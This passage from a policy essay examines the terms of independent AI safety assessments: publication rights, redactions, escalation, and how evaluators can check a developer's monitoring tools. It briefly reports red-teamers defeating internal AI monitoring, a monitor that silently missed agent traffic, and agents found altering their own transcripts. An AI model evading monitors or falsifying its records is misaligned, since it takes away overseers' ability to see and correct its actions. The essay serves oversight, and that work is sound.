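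Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). This is a serious reason for redaction, and a rule against hiding unfavourable findings would still allow it. It also supports sending the complete report to somebody outside the company, as the Digital Services Act requires.

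The terms didn't stop METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but said those models might plausibly have crossed one of Anthropic's own early warning thresholds. A right to disclose redactions can therefore protect a critical conclusion even if readers can't examine all the evidence for it.

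Under an unusual rule in OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week in August. Apollo can report the gap if the system's records show it, but needs OpenAI's confirmation if the records are missing. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

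Auditors would also want support for the engineer's statement, but they could report it and say that it is uncorroborated. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI decides whether readers learn of the statement. This protects the company from gossip, but also lets it withhold testimony that may be true.

Some developers may insist on a right to withdraw from an assessment before publication. Charnock and colleagues describe an exit clause that would let a developer block the findings but not an announcement of the assessment's purpose and dates, though they prefer a guarantee that the developer can't block publication. METR's terms for the Frontier Risk Report had allowed a company to withdraw without the public knowing. Even the exit clause would prevent that.

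If an evaluator and a developer can't agree about a serious problem, Charnock and colleagues propose escalating it to a senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, and then to the board or another oversight body. In later arrangements, the most serious unresolved cases could go to government. Anthropic's officer is McCandlish, who would have to hear any complaint about redactions he had already defended in public. An evaluator with such a complaint would need to be able to go straight to the board.

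### Checking the developer's tools

The rules are much clearer about people and money than about tools. Article 37 gives an auditor access to data and premises but doesn't specify who should build the software that analyses the data. The requirement in Appendix 3.5 concerns who conducts the evaluation. Illinois comes closer to a rule on tools, though indirectly, because generally accepted auditing standards would require an auditor to test evidence that the company's systems produced. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to use reproducible procedures where they can. Charnock and colleagues' recommended terms on evaluator independence cover editorial control, conflicts of interest, commercial ties and payment, but not whose AI model reads the evidence.

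Some of the voluntary assessments audit the developer's tests and monitoring, instead of just using them to audit something else. Transluce is examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR's *Updates* reports that one employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks in 2026 trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

An evaluator can combine four ways of checking a tool.

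| Method | What it can catch | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the developer's tool on planted faults | Failures to detect those kinds of fault, and false alarms | Kinds of fault that nobody planted, and later changes to the tool | Building realistic cases |
| Run a second tool from elsewhere | Mistakes or bias peculiar to the first tool | Errors that both tools make | Running it without leaking the data |
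| Repeat key checks by hand or with simple code | Wrong totals, missing records and misreadings in the sample | Rare problems outside the sample | Skilled people's time |
| Keep tamper-evident records | Changes made after recording | Events that nobody recorded, or recorded falsely | Installing the system in advance |

The flaw that METR found at Anthropic shows that more elaborate checks aren't always better. If an evaluator had planted misconduct in ordinary Claude Code activity, the monitor might have caught every case, because it was working properly on everything it received. A second AI monitor with the same input would have missed the same activity, and a tamper-evident copy of the monitor's records would have had the same gap.

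Comparing the number of requests the servers handled with the number the monitor received could have revealed the problem. For example, if the servers handled 1,000,000 requests from internal agents in a week and the monitor received only 920,000, a few lines of code would show that the monitor hadn't received 80,000 of them. The server records also belong to the developer, so they aren't fully independent, but the company keeps them for a different purpose, and a labelling error in the monitor wouldn't affect them.

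It therefore makes sense for an evaluator to start with the simplest checks, first comparing totals, then planting faults, and then having people read a sample of the results. A second AI model would be most useful for conclusions that depend on judgment, such as whether an agent meant to deceive someone. An evaluator can't create tamper-evident records after the event, so the agreement has to provide for them before the work begins. The case for these records is stronger now that agents have been found altering their own transcripts. In October 2026 METR argued that the tools companies use to observe their AI systems should count as security-critical infrastructure.

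Embedding can also make an evaluator more dependent on the developer's tools. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed laptops, activity logs and limits on removing notes, all of which protect secrets. But the developer can see what the evaluator searches for and in what order. If that information reached the team being examined, it could prepare for the next check. A developer could keep the logs with its security staff and record who else opened them.

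### What stricter terms could cost

The most concrete objection is security, because deeper remote access would make an evaluator a more attractive target. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. Working in the developer's offices reduces this risk. European bank inspectors work on site in lockable offices, with read-only access to the relevant systems.

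Trade secrets are harder to protect, because an evaluator who learns a training method still knows it after the audit. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators and making them wait before they join a competitor. They point out that evaluators under strong restrictions could pose less risk of leaking secrets than the developer's own employees, who may be free to join a competitor immediately. But a long wait would deter some of the few people qualified to do the work.

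That shortage is already serious. If METR placed six employees at each company that signed the White House document (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI), it would need 36, which is most of its full-time staff. Several evaluators could share the work, but most are small too. Developers will probably have to choose between waiting for the field to grow and accepting less thorough assessments now.

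Evaluators who stay for years may also come to think like the company's staff. Anthropic's request that its employees treat the METR team as colleagues helps with access but could also create a familiarity threat. Charnock and colleagues propose rotating evaluators, or having people from their home organisation who don't work at the company review the findings. Senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking a job at certain banks they have supervised. A drawback of rotation is that each new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems from the beginning.

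Developers also take a legal risk when they invite outside assessors. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A developer could fear that an honest assessment would be used against it in a lawsuit, while a competitor that had refused to be assessed would have no such report to disclose. This is a stronger argument for legally requiring all large developers to be assessed than for offering weaker terms to volunteers.

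A remaining concern is that developers will stop cooperating if evaluators ask for too much. Anthropic's negotiations offer some evidence against this. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and Anthropic had since become more open. Anthropic gave METR better terms and still went ahead. One negotiation during a period of intense public attention doesn't show that other developers would do the same, or that Anthropic would after a damaging report.

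Evaluators could deal with this uncertainty by separating the terms they need from those they want. They might accept a pilot with a smaller scope or a shorter visit, provided they could publish its limits and any unfavourable findings. A company that refused those conditions could still hire the evaluators as consultants, but it shouldn't be able to advertise the result as an independent assessment.
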